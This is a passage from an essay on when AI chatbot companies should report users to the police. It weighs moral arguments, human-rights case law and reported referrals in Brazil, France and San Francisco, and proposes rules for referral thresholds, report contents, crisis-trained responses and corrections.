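The arithmetic treats a harm the company causes as no worse than an equal harm it fails to prevent. Many people reject that. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued in 1967 that the duty not to injure people is generally stronger than the duty to help them. She imagined a judge who can stop a riot only by framing an innocent person and having him executed. Most of us think he must refuse, even though more people will die if he does.

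By the same reasoning, a company that sends armed officers to a novelist's home takes part in harming him, whereas a company that stays silent about an attacker fails to prevent someone else's crime. The formula can account for this difference by giving H extra weight. If a harm the company helps to cause counts ten times as much as one it fails to prevent, the bar rises from 3% to 25%. The bar would exceed 50% only if such a harm counted more than 30 times as much.

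The comparison with the judge isn't very close, though. The judge knows the man is innocent and needs the man's death to calm the rioters. The company doesn't know whether the user is innocent, and it gains nothing if a harmless person suffers. It is more like a driver who takes an ambulance through a red light, putting other people at a small risk to save a patient. A complete ban on risking harm to innocent people would rule out ambulances and nearly all police work. Foot's distinction seems to justify giving H some extra weight, but how much is a matter of judgement, and neither two nor ten seems absurd.

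### What if the user did nothing to deserve the risk?

Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who works on self-defence and war, argues that people become liable to defensive harm when they are morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. An attacker who is hurt when the police disarm him has no grounds for complaint, because he created the danger. But a wrongly reported user has usually created no danger, and a user whose account was hijacked did not write the reported messages.

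Some wrongly reported users are partly responsible. If the San Francisco man was joking, he still chose to write that he had bought a rifle and to name a real person as his target. He has less to complain about than a novelist does, at least if he knew, as many users don't, that staff might read what he wrote.

The more general reply is that blameless people often have to bear burdens for the safety of others. Courts compel witnesses to testify, and health authorities quarantine travellers who turn out not to be infected. We accept quarantine because the danger is serious and because the authorities can be required to keep it short, treat people decently and make up for their losses.

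This reply is convincing, but it requires more than its supporters usually offer. If a harmless user bears a burden for everyone else's safety, somebody owes that user an explanation, a corrected record and probably money. A company could pay for lost wages and legal fees whether or not its reviewers were at fault. Compensation would reduce the harm to the user and give the company a reason, which it mostly lacks now, to avoid weak referrals.

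How the risks and benefits are spread among users also matters. If every user faced the same one-in-a-million risk of a mistaken report and gained the same protection from attackers, each might reasonably agree in advance to such reporting. But an undocumented immigrant or a deaf man who lives alone stands to lose far more from a mistaken police visit, so this argument is weaker for them.

### Does it matter that the company starts the chain?

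An AI company that sends the police to a harmless user is more responsible for the harm than a neighbour who reports a threat they happened to hear through the wall. The company sells a product in which people confide, scans what they write and decides which of them to report.

Defenders of referral answer that the police, not the company, choose how to respond. The company only passes on what it knows, and officers can phone, make enquiries or do nothing. OpenAI takes a similar position in its October 2026 post, crediting the police, families and professionals with "critical authority, context and real-world reach".

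OpenAI reported a Brazilian farmer to the FBI. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) reports that state police arrested him on 19 June, three days after the Ministry of Justice sent them the case. The police hurried because they believed he planned to kill his son before 20 June. He was released after 54 days in custody because the investigation was taking too long, not because he had been cleared. By mid-September he had not been charged.

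OpenAI didn't choose to detain him for 54 days, but it knew that it was reporting a threat to kill a child, which any police force would treat as urgent. When officers make their own choices, they take on part of the responsibility, but the company is still responsible for the consequences it could foresee. It is also fully responsible for what it wrote, because the police can only judge the information they have.

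The company's involvement can also be a reason to report. In April 2026, Florida's authorities opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT played a part in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026). OpenAI denies that it did and says ChatGPT gave only information that was already public. But if a chatbot has helped someone plan an attack, the company has stronger duties than a bystander would, both to the victims and to the user. Its involvement therefore does not clearly raise or lower the bar for reporting.

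### Human rights standards

Human rights law imposes duties on both sides of this choice, mostly on states. The leading case on protecting people from violence is *Osman v. United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1998. A London teacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. Over many months the police heard about the teacher's behaviour and about attacks on the family's property. In 1988 the teacher shot and wounded Ahmet and killed Ahmet's father.

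The Court held that a state breaches the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person from someone else's crime, and failed to take reasonable steps that might have averted it. The duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the police, who also have to respect the suspect's rights. The family lost on this point because the Court found that the evidence available at the time did not show such a risk. It also refused to blame the police for giving weight to the presumption of innocence.

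A risk can be "real" without being probable. In *Rabone v. Pennine Care* (2012), a hospital had let a suicidal patient go home for a weekend. Experts put her risk of suicide at about 5% on the first day, rising to 20% on the third, and the UK Supreme Court treated that as a real risk. It also accepted that "immediate" means present and continuing. The case concerned a hospital's special duty to a suicidal patient, so it doesn't set a figure for threats to others. But it shows that judges can take a 5% risk of death seriously, which fits the lower bars in the table.

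The *Osman* duty applies to the state and does not oblige a company to report anyone. But once a company reports a threat to a named person, European police know about it and may breach the right to life if they do nothing. The reply that the police are free to choose their response is therefore less convincing in Europe. Police in the United States have more freedom, because the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution does not generally require the state to protect people from private violence.

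Harmless users have rights too. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the police may arrest someone on reasonable suspicion of an offence, or when detention is reasonably necessary to prevent one. In *S., V. and A. v. Denmark* (2018), which concerned men detained for some hours to prevent football violence, the European Court of Human Rights accepted short preventive detention, but only if the authorities can identify a specific offence, in particular its place, time and victims. These are very close to the details that OpenAI no longer requires a user to state before it refers them to the police. A referral without these details might justify enquiries, but it would be a poor basis for detaining someone.

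A case in France came close to this limit. On 3 April 2026, RAID, a tactical police unit, arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg* (2026) attributes the alert to the FBI, and does not establish that OpenAI had reported him. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and after his release from custody the authorities sent him to hospital against his will. It is not known whether he was ever dangerous, but the authorities detained him twice over a conversation that led to no charge.

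The right to privacy is not absolute either. Under the European Convention, a state may interfere with it if the law allows the interference, the aim is legitimate and the measure is necessary and proportionate. A measure is necessary, roughly, if nothing less intrusive would achieve the aim, and the formula accounts for this by lowering B when another response is available. A measure is proportionate if the expected good is worth the intrusion, which is the comparison the whole inequality makes. But a court would also require a fair procedure and some way to challenge the decision, and the formula includes neither.

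The main international standard for companies is the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under them, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by others, and companies should respect human rights by not causing or contributing to harm and by dealing with any harm in which they are involved. An AI company should therefore avoid both letting its chatbot help an attacker and carelessly exposing a user to arrest.

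Under the principles, companies should also look for harm they may be doing, track whether their response works, and help remedy harm they have caused or contributed to. A company that never finds out what happened to the people it referred cannot do any of this. The principles also recommend a complaints procedure, which is another reason to tell users about a referral.

### When to refer

A workable default is to refer a user to the police when at least about one in ten people who wrote such a conversation in such circumstances would be a real danger to someone's life. The 3% figure is based on the assumptions that referrals deter nobody and that reviewers judge risk accurately. A 10% bar leaves some room for both to be wrong. It is still far below "more likely than not", which would leave too many victims unprotected.

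The company should set the bar lower if many people may die within hours and only the police could prevent the deaths, and higher if a relative or counsellor could deal with the problem and there is time to try.

No reviewer can reliably tell a 10% risk from a 3% risk by reading a conversation. A company therefore has to translate its risk threshold into facts that a reviewer can look for, such as a recent purchase, a visit to the victim's street or a history of harassment. It can then test those facts on old cases. Wishing somebody dead should never be enough for a report, because many harmless people write it. Cheon and colleagues' eight criteria are a sensible list, and a company that departs from it should say which facts it uses instead.

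Imminence matters mainly because it rules out alternatives to calling the police. If a user says that he will attack tonight, the company can't wait for another message or write to his sister. If he talks about next year, it can do both with little risk. The company should therefore check an undated threat more thoroughly before referring it to the police, but it should not rule out a referral.

Under these rules, OpenAI was probably right to report the Brazilian farmer. The alleged messages identified a child and set a date. According to BBC News Mundo, investigators also say he researched poisons, including ricin, and reworded questions to get past ChatGPT's safeguards. Patricia Peck, a professor of digital law quoted by InternetUA, would recognise a duty to act when a conversation reveals a specific victim, the means and an immediate risk, as this one allegedly did.

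The user may still turn out to be harmless. The head of the state's cybercrime police says officers corroborated everything the platform had sent them. But they found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope that might point to suicide, and neither proves a plan to kill a child. They were still examining his phone to learn whether he had contacted a hired killer, as he had allegedly told ChatGPT. A company can make a reasonable decision and still wrongly report someone, so it needs rules for what happens after a report as well as for when to make one.

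### What to tell the police

The company should quote the user's words and leave conclusions about intent to others. When Anthropic reported the San Francisco man, it told officers that he intended to kill its employees, according to a police report described in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. Anthropic could only infer that intent from what he had written. It had good reason to worry, and a few days later guards stopped a man in its lobby who said that an executive would be killed. But an officer who hears that a man "wrote that he had bought a rifle" can take the threat seriously without believing the company has established that he had a plan.

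The quotation should include the chatbot's replies. The Brazilian police confirmed that they received the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI would not tell the BBC why. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer quoted by InternetUA, says investigators need the whole conversation rather than an excerpt. With it, they could check whether the chatbot had been steering the farmer.

Her demand conflicts with the aim of sending as little as possible to protect privacy. The two are easier to reconcile if the company sends material in stages. The first report could contain the alarming messages, the replies around them and any passage that might give them an innocent meaning. Cheon and colleagues want the police to use legal process to get anything more, and the police could do that before asking a court to charge or detain anyone. The company should meanwhile preserve the full conversation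 and give the user a copy on request. Otherwise, a user whose account it has closed may be unable to open messages that would help clear them.

A report to the police should also include the company's doubts. For example, a useful report might say that someone using the account wrote at 11 p.m. on Tuesday that he would shoot his manager on Friday, and named the manager. It might add that the same account contains 40 pages of a crime novel with a similar scene, that the company has no evidence that the user owns a gun, and that it hasn't established who was typing. It should end with the phone number of someone who has read the conversation and will answer at any hour.

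### When to ask for a crisis-trained response

If a conversation contains signs of suicide risk, psychosis, confusion or a disability that officers could misread, the company should say so at the top of the report and ask for someone with crisis training. The police may have nobody with that training to send, and they may rightly insist on sending armed officers first if there could be a gun, but officers will still know from the request what to expect.

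The farmer's alleged messages show why this can be urgent. In one that the BBC saw, he wrote about buying a gun and shooting at the police so that they would kill him. Without a warning, officers may walk into the confrontation he wanted. A warning would protect them as much as him, because they could keep their distance, call a negotiator, or wait until he leaves the house.

According to the public account, the Strasbourg man's psychiatric history came out only after a tactical unit had arrested him. A company often wouldn't know about such a history, but it should tell the police about any signs of illness in the chat, so that they can ask a doctor or relative before choosing which unit to send.

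### When to withdraw or correct a report

A company should withdraw a referral if it learns that the central fact was wrong, for example because the threat came from a novel or because somebody else had taken over the account. It should correct the referral if a detail was wrong but the worry remains. If the user later writes "I was only joking", the company should tell the police but should not withdraw the referral for that reason alone, since someone planning an attack could write the same thing.

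Speed matters most in the first hours, when officers may already be on their way. The company should call the desk that took the report, confirm the correction in writing, and ask for proof that it has reached the officers. Before making a referral, a company should find out whom it would call to withdraw it.

If the police find no danger, the company should correct its own records, provide a letter that an employer or immigration lawyer could use, and reopen the user's account unless there is a separate reason to keep it closed. It should also tell the user about the referral once the danger has passed. Cheon and colleagues would allow the company to delay or withhold this notice where it would obstruct an investigation or increase the risk, but they want the company to record its reasons. Reviewing those reasons at fixed intervals, say every 90 days, would stop a temporary delay from becoming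 permanent.

All of this depends on the police reporting back. They have no general duty to do so, and privacy rules may limit what they can share. A company could at least ask, for every referral, whether officers found evidence of danger beyond the conversation.

### Which rules each side could accept

People who disagree about the bar could still agree on much of the rest.

| Rule | Those who want earlier reporting | Those who want strict conditions | Those who prefer an unarmed response |
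|---|---|---|---|
| Refer only threats of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refer at about a one-in-ten chance of real danger | Yes, though many would go lower | Only if the harm is imminent and the target identifiable, or preparations are concrete | Only if nothing gentler would work |
| Try another response first if there is time | Reluctantly | Yes | Yes |
| Quote both sides of the chat and state doubts | Yes | Yes, if the excerpt stays short | Yes |
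| Ask for a crisis-trained response | Yes, alongside officers | Yes | Yes, without officers where that is safe |
| Correct mistakes quickly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tell the user afterwards | Only when the police agree | Yes | Yes |

The rules on content and correction get the widest support because they add almost no risk for potential victims. People who want more referrals have a particular reason to back them, because if each mistake does less harm, H falls and the formula allows a lower bar. In the simplest example, halving H from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers the bar from about 3% to under 2%. People who want strict conditions may be wary for the same reason, since a company could use a gentler procedure as an excuse to report more users.

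People disagree most about whether to report a user who may well be dangerous but has named no target or date and made no visible preparations. Supporters of earlier reporting would refer this user at an estimated risk of 10%, because they expect the police to find out more. Supporters of strict conditions would not, even if they accepted the estimate, because they object to reports based on prediction alone. Better data on outcomes would not change their minds, but it could persuade people who prefer an unarmed response. They would have less reason to keep the police away if a call from a friend usually failed to calm such users. If most users did calm down after a call, police would add little and the bar should be high.
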